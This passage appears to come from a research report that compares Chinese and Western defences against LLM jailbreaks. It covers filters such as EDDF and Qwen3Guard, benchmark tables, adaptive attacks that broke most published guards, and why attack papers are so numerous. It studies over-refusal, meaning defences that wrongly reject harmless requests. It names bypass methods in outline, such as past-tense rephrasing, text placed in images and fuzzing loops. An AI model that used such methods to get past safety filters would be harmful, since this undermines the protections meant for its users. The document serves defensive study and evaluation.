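For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,050 harmless requests. A filter that looks accurate on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests may therefore be very annoying in everyday use. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. Blocking a nurse's question about overdoses is worse than sending it to another program for a closer look.

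Researchers from five mainland universities, including Sichuan and Peking, developed the essence-driven defence framework (EDDF), a filter designed to recognise the strategy behind an attack (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*). The "essence" is a short description of a jailbreak's methods without its details.

To prepare the filter, a language model describes the strategies in a collection of known jailbreaks, and another program converts the descriptions into vectors. When a new request arrives, a language model describes it the same way. The filter finds up to five similar descriptions in its database and gives them, along with the original jailbreaks, to a language model that makes the final decision. The last step matters because a harmless request can also use role-play or an unusual format.

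The researchers tested the filter with Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model on known jailbreaks and on new variations of them. They measured over-refusal on harmless requests that sounded dangerous or had the form of a jailbreak. The table shows some of the results.

| Defence | Attack success, known jailbreaks | Attack success, new variations | Harmless requests wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDDF | 5.8% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
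| Intention analysis | 12.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Self-reminder | 16.4% | 36.6% | 12.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.0% | 42.4% | 8.3% |

EDDF had the lowest attack success rate by a wide margin and rejected few harmless requests. Intention analysis, which asks the model to identify what the user wants before answering, rejected more than a third of the harmless requests, so on these figures it would be impractical.

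The test favoured EDDF because its database came from the same known jailbreaks that the researchers used in the test, and the new variations were reworkings of those jailbreaks. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can't stop attacks whose strategies are missing from the database. The false-alarm rate also depended heavily on how many similar examples the filter retrieved. It was 2.2% with five examples, 7.6% with three and 10.2% with seven. Without separate data for choosing this number, the 2.2% rate is likely to be somewhat optimistic.

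EDDF performs much worse with a cheaper language model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attack success rose to 25.9% and false alarms to 17.2%. Even the best version wrongly flagged about 2.18% of the harmless requests in the test. That rate should be lower in ordinary use, because most users don't write requests like those in the test. The filter also calls a language model at least twice for each request, which adds cost and delay.

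The Western method closest to EDDF is Rapid Response, from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, which updates a defence after seeing a few examples of a new jailbreak. In the EDDF study, the new variations had attack success rates of 45% to 80% against four versions of Rapid Response. The study left out a fifth version that retrains the guard model, so it did not test the whole method.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can be compared with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Qwen3Guard sorts requests and answers into safe, controversial and unsafe, and services can block or allow controversial material depending on how strict they want to be. One version checks an answer while the chat model is still generating it. To build Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, uses a language model to generate many examples of each, and trains filters on those examples.

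Anthropic's 2026 successor reduces the compute needed by running a light check on every conversation and a heavier one only on suspicious conversations. If the light check takes 1% as much compute as writing the answer, the heavier one takes 25%, and 5% of conversations need both, the average is 1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%, compared with 25% if every conversation received the heavier check. The second check can also remove many of the first check's false alarms.

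Alibaba published Qwen3Guard's weights, so an attacker can run it privately and try an unlimited number of inputs. Anthropic keeps its filters on its own servers, where it can watch for repeated attempts and close accounts. A lower attack success rate against Anthropic's system could reflect this secrecy and monitoring rather than a better classifier. Publishing the weights also lets anyone use Qwen3Guard or check its errors.

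Safety filters can considerably change the result of a jailbreak study. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that nearly every jailbreak technique they tested could be detected by at least one filter. They concluded that studies of models without filters may have overestimated the practical danger. But a company that used all the filters together would also get the false alarms from each one. If their errors were independent, five filters that each flag 1% of harmless requests would together flag 4.9%.

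### Defences for images

A text filter doesn't protect a vision-language model from a harmful picture. Fudan University's BlueSuffix treats the picture and the text separately before they reach the model. One program removes small changes to the picture's pixels, and another rewrites the text to make any hidden intention clearer. A third, trained by trial and error, adds protective wording to the end of the request. The defender doesn't need the model's weights, so this method can also protect commercial models.

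Cleaning pixels should help most against optimised pictures like those from Beihang University. It should help less against Tsinghua's FigStep, which displays a harmful request as readable text, because cleaning that preserves the picture also preserves the words. The added wording therefore has to help the model recognise the harm that remains. A fair test would also include harmless photographs of signs and documents, because without them a defence that stopped the model from reading pictures would look very safe.

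### A common test of both countries' defences

Chen and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of Chinese and Western defences. Their benchmark comes from an institute of state-owned China Telecom, with co-authors from several mainland universities. They tested 29 defences on the same model, Vicuna-7B, against 19 attacks, using 342 harmful requests.

The table covers ten of these defences, mostly from universities. Of those not yet described, RA-LLM repeatedly deletes random parts of a request and checks whether the model refuses what remains. ICD shows the model examples of refusals before each request. Safety-Tuned LLaMAs adds safety examples to training, and DELMAN edits a few of the weights associated with harmful answers. The averages are calculated from the results for each attack.

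| Defence | Country of main institution | Average attack success | Success of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 51% | 78% |
| RA-LLM | United States | 13% | 52% |
| ICD | China | 15% | 53% |
| CAVGAN | China | 20% | 46% |
| Safety-Tuned LLaMAs | United States | 25% | 61% |
| EDDF | China | 25% | 59% |
| RPO | United States | 26% | 61% |
| DELMAN | China | 31% | 50% |
| SafeDecoding | United States | 32% | 64% |
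| RAIN | China | 34% | 68% |
| RePE | United States | 34% | 63% |

The average is 25% for the five Chinese defences and 26% for the five American ones. The differences within each country are much larger. ICD and RAIN both have authors at Peking University, but ICD's average is less than half RAIN's. RAIN may be at a disadvantage because it protects small models least, and Vicuna-7B is small.

The column for the strongest attack is a better guide to how the defences would hold up against a determined attacker. By this measure, none of the ten defences comes close to stopping jailbreaks. An attack that puts requests in the past tense succeeded at least 35% of the time against each of the 29 defences, compared with 54% without a defence.

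The benchmark's main comparison reports only attack success, so a defence can improve its score by refusing too much. In tests by Mo and colleagues, for example, ICD lowered GPT-3.5's MMLU score from 64.6 to 46.1, far more than prompt adversarial tuning did.

The choice of judge also affects the results. When Chen and colleagues had 19 judges score the PAIR attack on an undefended Vicuna-7B, the success rate ranged from 2% to 98%, so differences of a few percentage points in the table are not meaningful. Vicuna-7B dates from 2023 and had weak safety training, so the success rates don't apply to current systems.

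### Published defences under adaptive attack

The security of a defence depends on the highest success rate that any attack someone could carry out would have against it. A test with 19 attacks finds only the highest rate among those 19, and a stronger attack may exist. More tests can show that a defence is weak but can't prove that it is secure.

Nasr and colleagues argued that most researchers stop searching for attacks too early. They tested 12 published defences using the same basic loop as fuzzing, but adjusted it to each defence and gave it much more computing power. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out false successes from the automatic scoring.

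The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For one model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four guard models failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%. Combining several guards did not solve the problem.

More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they defeated every challenge. On a selected group of challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the people 100%. A challenge counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so these figures don't show that a typical person is better than the program.

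The 12 defences all appear to come from the United States and include none of the Chinese defences discussed here, so the study is no evidence that Chinese defences are weaker or stronger. It is also more informative about prompt injection than jailbreaks, since it tested only RPO and circuit breakers as jailbreak defences.

The Chinese groups' own adaptive tests were much less demanding. Xiang and colleagues reported that two automated attacks, GPTFuzzer and PAIR, had a 0% success rate against EDDF. PAIR had succeeded only 12% of the time without a defence, so its failure is weak evidence that EDDF works. Neither attack was designed to exploit EDDF's known weakness, which is attack strategies missing from its database.

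Mo and colleagues, who developed prompt adversarial tuning, also disagree with Nasr and colleagues about how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Mo and colleagues consider resistance to white-box attackers an ideal rather than a practical goal, because a company can keep its defensive prompt and weights secret. Nasr and colleagues follow the usual rule in computer security that a defence should work even if the attacker knows its design.

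The secrecy argument is somewhat persuasive for a hosted service, but not for an open-weight model, because anyone running the model can leave out the defensive prompt.

### Nationality, access and testing standards

There is little evidence that the quality of a defence depends on its developers' nationality. University groups in both countries use similar methods, test them on the same few open models and get similar results in the common test. Many projects, including RAIN, are also international collaborations.

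Access to production systems matters more. A company with this access can combine training with filters, study real requests, update its defences after an attack and limit repeated attempts. In the benchmark, attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time on average, compared with 31% to 51% for the open-weight models. Chen and colleagues attribute the generally lower rates of commercial models partly to content moderation. But access alone doesn't guarantee safety, since attacks on xAI's Grok-3, also a commercial model, succeeded 42% of the time on average.

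The largest measured differences come from how defences are tested. A different attack raised the success rate against prompt adversarial tuning from about 2% to 25%, and several American defences that had blocked almost every attack blocked almost none when the attacks were stronger. The attack success rate against SafeDecoding was 4% in one laboratory's tests and 27% in another's. By comparison, the Chinese and American averages differ by one point.

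Researchers could test this conclusion by running the same adaptive attacks, with the same computing budget, against matched pairs of defences. For example, they could compare prompt adversarial tuning with RPO, and CAVGAN with circuit breakers. They would also need to send each defence the same harmless requests and record the delay it adds. To compare Qwen3Guard with Constitutional Classifiers, they would need the companies to give outside testers equal access to both filters and not ban their accounts.

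## Whether the emphasis on attacks is distinctively Chinese, and what explains it

If Chinese researchers write more attack papers than defence papers, that emphasis is distinctivelyChinese only if it is stronger than it is among researchers elsewhere. For example, if Chinese groups wrote 200 attack papers and 100 defence papers, and American groups wrote 100 and 50, China would have twice as many attack papers, but both countries would have two for every defence paper.

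### Concordia AI's database

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, keeps a database of Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI (mainly the most capable models). *The State of AI Safety in China* sorts the papers from April 2023 to May 2024 by research direction. The most common was alignment, defined as controlling how AI systems tend to behave and making their actions benefit society. It ranked ahead of robustness, the category with the clearest examples of attacks, although Concordia AI described the robustness work as strong. The database was small, with about 130 papers in total, based on Concordia AI's averages of 6 a month for seven months and nearly 15 a month for the next six.

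This ranking counts against the idea that attacks dominate Chinese safety research as a whole. It is weaker evidence about jailbreak research, because the categories don't separate attacks from defences. Concordia AI defines robustness as resilience to outside disturbance, which covers both. A defence that changes a model's training, such as Peking University's Safe RLHF, could count as alignment. Attack research is also spread over several categories. ToolSword, Fudan University's test of tool-using models, appears under systemic safety. The definition of monitoring includes backdoors, also called "Trojans", but the Peking University study of backdoors in shopping agents appears under robustness.

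The selection rules may also leave out attacks. Concordia AI accepted preprints and published papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, but only if they studied large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. It counts Llama 2 as a frontier model but not GPT-3, so a jailbreak of Llama 2 could qualify but an attack on an older classifier such as BERT could not. Concordia AI acknowledges that this rule excludes many safety-relevant papers. It also excludes work on security topics such as data security and the protection of model weights, but includes work on hostile inputs to frontier models.

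These exclusions would lower the share of attacks only if attacks were more common among the excluded papers than among the rest. That is plausible for security topics but less clear for small models, because the rule removes defences such as Tsinghua's ONION along with the attacks they were meant to stop.

The database isn't limited to universities either. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about one in ten of the database's papers. The 2024 edition also includes work from ByteDance researchers based in the United States.

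The ranking is now more than two years old. Concordia AI released new editions in 2025 and 2026, the latter on 14 July according to AI Safety in China. According to *Nathan Goes to China*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast episode about a July 2026 visit, the database was growing by 50 to 60 papers a month by the middle of that year. If output rose steadily from 15 papers a month to 55, the database gained almost 900 papers after the 2024 count, several times the number that count covered, so the order of the categories could have changed.

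Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, shows that the later work is varied. Issue #19, from early 2025, highlights papers on superalignment, the problem of controlling systems more capable than people. Issue #23 highlights research on protein models and self-replicating agents, and a 2026 issue covers agent security, the internal workings of models and AI for science. The editors chose these papers for interest, so the selection can't be used to calculate each topic's share of the research.

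### How a search can make attacks dominate

Singh and Gupta found a very different picture in their sample of 410 publications on language-model security. Jailbreaks and other hostile inputs were central to the field, and "jailbreak" was among the most prominent recent topics. Much of this follows from their search. A paper had to mention a language model, security or vulnerability, and at least one of several attacks or leaks, such as jailbreaking, prompt injection or model extraction. The search terms did not name any defences.

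Singh and Gupta did this because the broader security terms they had tried returned too many irrelevant papers. They then relied on the search without screening the results by hand.

Searching for papers by the names of attacks can greatly overstate the share that describe attacks. Suppose that of 1,000 safety papers, 200 describe attacks, 300 describe defences and 500 are about something else. The search would return all 200 attack papers, the 180 defence papers (60%) that mention an attack by name, and none of the other 500. Attack papers would make up 53% of the results, compared with 20% of all the safety papers.

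Keyword counts also don't distinguish research on attacks from research on defenses. A paper about stopping jailbreaks will probably list "jailbreak" as a keyword, just as a paper about a new jailbreak would, so the word's prominence shows only how many researchers work on the problem.

Even within the sample, the result depends on the type of analysis. Jailbreaks and prompt injection have strong links to other subjects in Singh and Gupta's keyword network. But their thematic map places prompt injection and adversarial machine learning among the peripheral and less developed topics, and cybersecurity and network security at the center.

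The study also provides no evidence that an interest in jailbreaks is distinctively Chinese, because it did not compare countries. The most cited paper it covered, with 313 citations, was the Berkeley paper by Wei and colleagues.

### Attacks and defences by country

Nobody appears to have published the ratio of attack papers to defence papers by country. Even a worldwide ratio depends on how the papers are classified. The LessWrong post's counts for three large machine-learning conferences give 1.4 red-teaming papers for every safeguard paper, excluding papers on adversarial robustness, which covers both attacks and defences. Counting all the robustness papers as attacks would make the ratio 2.9 to 1, and counting them all as defences would make it 0.6 to 1.

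The best sign of a national difference comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory's broader categories, in which China has 1.3 articles on adversarial machine learning for every article on AI safety and the United States has about 0.5. China therefore seems to specialise more in adversarial machine learning, but that category doesn't separate research on attacks from research on defences.

Concordia AI's 2024 report highlights a small sample of 24 works, which the table sorts by main purpose. Where the report mentions papers on a topic without giving a number, they count as one work. The third column covers works whose first-named institution is a mainland university.

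| Main purpose | All | Mainland universities | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4 | 3 | Backdoors in agents, altered images, groups of agents, requests written as code |
| Test or benchmark | 4 | 2 | Tool use, dangerous abilities, Chinese values |
| Protection | 8 | 3 | Unlearning, watermarks, deepfake detection, safety guidelines, chemical misuse |
| Other | 8 | 7 | Alignment of agents, values across languages, internal workings of models, risks in science |

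The sample has twice as many protective works as attacks overall, but equal numbers of each among works from universities. None of the eight protective works appears to be designed mainly to stop jailbreaks. The closest are those on unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a model and could make a successful jailbreak less harmful. All four robustness examples are attacks, which suggests that attacks can dominate robustness research even when they are a small part of safety research.

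Some of the labels are debatable. ToolSword, for example, includes jailbreaks and could count as an attack, which would give the universities four attacks and three protective works. Concordia AI names institutions without always saying who led the work. It also chose the works as notable examples and left out RAIN, a defence from the same period with Peking University authors. Most importantly, there is no American sample to compare this one with, so it can't show whether the emphasis is distinctively Chinese.

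The podcast The Cognitive Revolution discusses a later group of eight Chinese papers, from December 2024 to April 2026, of which only one clearly presents an attack. Three test for dangerous or deceptive behaviour, two study the internal workings of models and two propose ways to make AI systems more resistant. This group is no more representative, because the host used the papers to illustrate similarities with Western research.

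### Security departments and older specialities

There is no established Chinese preference for studying attacks, but China's large output of research on hostile inputs still needs an explanation. Several explanations could be true at once, so the most useful evidence is a finding that only one of them predicts.

Many Chinese attack papers come from computer security researchers, who routinely look for faults. If this explains the emphasis, security departments should write most of the attack papers, and other Chinese departments should focus on attacks no more than similar departments abroad. The connection is well documented for the fuzzing studies, which have authors at Wuhan and Huazhong universities and adapted a method of testing software. Chinese official bodies also combine AI safety with cybersecurity. According to AI Safety in China, the vice-chairs of the country's AI safety standards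 group come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute, a centre for evaluating information security, and CAICT, the think tank that runs official model tests.

Even if researchers in the same kind of department behaved identically everywhere, the share of attack papers could differ between countries because their mix of departments differs. Suppose security departments write three attack papers for every defence paper, and language-processing departments write equal numbers of each. If security departments produce 60% of the papers in China and 20% in the United States, and language-processing departments produce the rest, attacks would make up 65% of Chinese papers and 55% of American ones.

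The real proportions are unknown, so the size of this effect is conjecture. Security training can't be the whole explanation, because the language-processing groups at Tsinghua and Fudan also published attacks, while Wuhan University produced a defence, CAVGAN.

Researchers may also have carried on with an older speciality, adversarial machine learning. If so, many jailbreak papers should come from groups that attacked image and text classifiers before ChatGPT. There are documented examples at Tsinghua, where members of the natural language processing lab moved from word-substitution attacks to backdoors, and researchers used methods for altering images against Google's Bard. China's lead in adversarial machine learning makes it plausible that the same happened across the country.

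However, Singh and Gupta found a similar shift in the international literature, from adversarial machine learning in the early papers to jailbreaks in the later ones. An older speciality could give China more researchers ready to study jailbreaks without making them prefer attacks. The Tsinghua lab that created the hidden backdoor triggers, for example, had already created the ONION defence. This explanation therefore accounts for the volume of Chinese work better than for any imbalance towards attacks.

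### Money, careers and official tests

The Papillon study estimated that a black-box attack can cost only a few dollars per question. Training a large model to resist attacks costs far more. If cost explains the emphasis on attacks, poorly funded groups in every country should publish mainly black-box attacks, and groups with more computing power should publish more defences that change a model's training.

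Funding for Chinese safety research is limited outside state institutions. ChinaTalk reports that independent AI safety work in China has almost no money, while its writer estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and little of the Chinese money went to unfamiliar causes. A 2016 law also made it harder for foreign donors to support Chinese organisations.

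This evidence concerns independent organisations more than universities, which have other sources of money. Attacks are also not consistently cheaper than defences. A handwritten safety prompt costs almost nothing, while the MasterKey attack took hundreds of thousands of queries. The shortage of independent funding is documented, but how it affects the choice between attacks and defences is conjecture.

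The need to publish could have a similar effect. A new attack produces a high success rate, which is easy to report in an abstract. If universities reward the number of papers, researchers would probably publish many small variations on known attacks and seldom check later whether developers had fixed the weaknesses. The Cognitive Revolution reports that China has no equivalent of the American safety nonprofits and that universities do that work instead, so academic career incentives probably influence safety research more in China than in the United States.

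But the publication explanation is mostly conjecture. Neither the podcast nor ChinaTalk reports that Chinese universities favour attacks. Defence papers are publications too, and they can contain equally striking percentages if the researchers test their defences only against old attacks. American academics also need papers. Singh and Gupta found that most of the 1,493 authors in their international sample had written only one or two of the papers, so brief contributions to the field aren't peculiar to China.

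The evidence for official demand is stronger. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Chinese AI services go through a provincial review and then a national one, and for about six months in 2023 companies could not launch finished chatbots while the government wrote standards. These reviews, like CAICT's assessments, give companies a reason to look for harmful answers before officials do.

If official demand drives university research, the studies should use Chinese questions, follow the government's risk categories and test Chinese services. JailBench fits fairly well, since its 40 types of risk come from Chinese security requirements. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes another example, FLAMES, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory that tests for Chinese values such as harmony. Many other studies don't fit. CodeChameleon, for example, tested GPT-4 and Llama 2, which would do little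 to help a Chinese company prepare its own model for review.

The timing also suggests that regulation did not start this research. Tsinghua's research on attacking text classifiers began in 2019. Sheehan (2024) writes in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that interest in AI safety first grew within China's elite technical community and only later spread to top policy circles. Regulation may still have increased testing after 2023, but it also creates demand for defences. *AI Safety in China* reports that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, included safety guardrails and agent safety among its priorities for 2026.

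### Why attacks are easier to prove

Attacks may be easier to demonstrate than defences in every country. One verified harmful answer is enough to show that an attack can work, but a defence that has stopped every attack tried so far may still fail against the next one. If a defence has a 98% chance of stopping each new attack, and the results are independent, it has about a 13% chance of stopping 100 in a row.

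If this difference explains the emphasis, attack papers should outnumber defence papers by a similar margin everywhere, after allowing for the kinds of department involved. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they tested, which is good evidence that the difference exists.

The logical advantage of attacks is documented, but it is conjecture that this advantage leads researchers to write fewer defence papers. Most of those broken defences had looked strong in their original tests, and if reviewers accept a test against weak attacks, a researcher can publish a defence almost as easily as an attack. Defences are not scarce either, since the common benchmark by Chen and colleagues included more defences than attacks.

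The older specialities and the security background are the explanations with the most direct evidence, because particular people and methods moved from one field to the other. They can explain why China publishes so much about hostile inputs even if its researchers don't neglect defences more than Americans do.

### Useful tests and repeated findings

Outside tests are most valuable when developers publish few results of their own. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies from 2021 to September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results at or before launch. It counted only results for a named model, such as tests of jailbreak resistance or dangerous abilities, and ignored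 general claims about safety training.

The companies may have tested many of the other models privately, and the review has no comparable figure for American developers. But users can't examine private tests, so for many Chinese models, a university paper may be the most detailed public evidence of how they respond to a jailbreak.

Official reviews fill only part of this gap because China mainly regulates services. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the reasoning is that few people can run the largest models on their own computers, so the company that provides the service has the most influence over its safety. This argument is weaker for small open-weight models, which many people can run, and for users abroad, whom Chinese regulators can't reach. University researchers often test small open-weight models without the filters of a hosted service.

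Chinese models also have more weaknesses for testers to find. The podcast's host considers their safeguards weaker than the best American ones, although he attributes most of the gap to OpenAI's and Anthropic's unusually strong results.

Some attack research leads directly to repairs. AI Safety in China reports that researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University working on the agent OpenClaw disclosed a vulnerability and released a patch. Tsinghua University and Ant Group proposed a security framework that covers five layers of the same agent's life cycle. In robotics, *When Alignment Fails* described attacks on models that turn images and instructions into actions. It appeared in November 2025. In April 2026, STRONG-VLA, which The Cognitive Revolution describes as a follow-up, proposed a way to make such models more resistant.

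Other attack papers add much less. A new script, cipher or story often shows again that a model understands more kinds of input than its safety training covers, as Wei and colleagues argued in 2023. Another example on an old model gives its developer little new information. Claims of higher success rates aren't always reliable, since the Papillon and AutoJailbreak studies got different results for which of three earlier methods was best. Members of Tsinghua's language lab also criticized studies with no realistic attacker.

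The claim that attack papers rarely improve models is harder to establish. GPTFuzzer, for example, was much less effective on Qwen2-7B than on its predecessor, Qwen1.5-7B. Alibaba may have trained the newer model on similar jailbreaks, or more general safety training may have had the same effect. The known responses of Chinese companies are mostly broad policies, but developers seldom disclose which published attacks they use.

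A study is more likely to help developers if it identifies a specific failure in a current model and includes a control they can run again after an update. CSSBench is a good example because it has clean and disguised versions of the same questions. A paper that raises the success rate on Vicuna-7B by a few points is much less useful, because switching to a different judge could change the rate by more than that.
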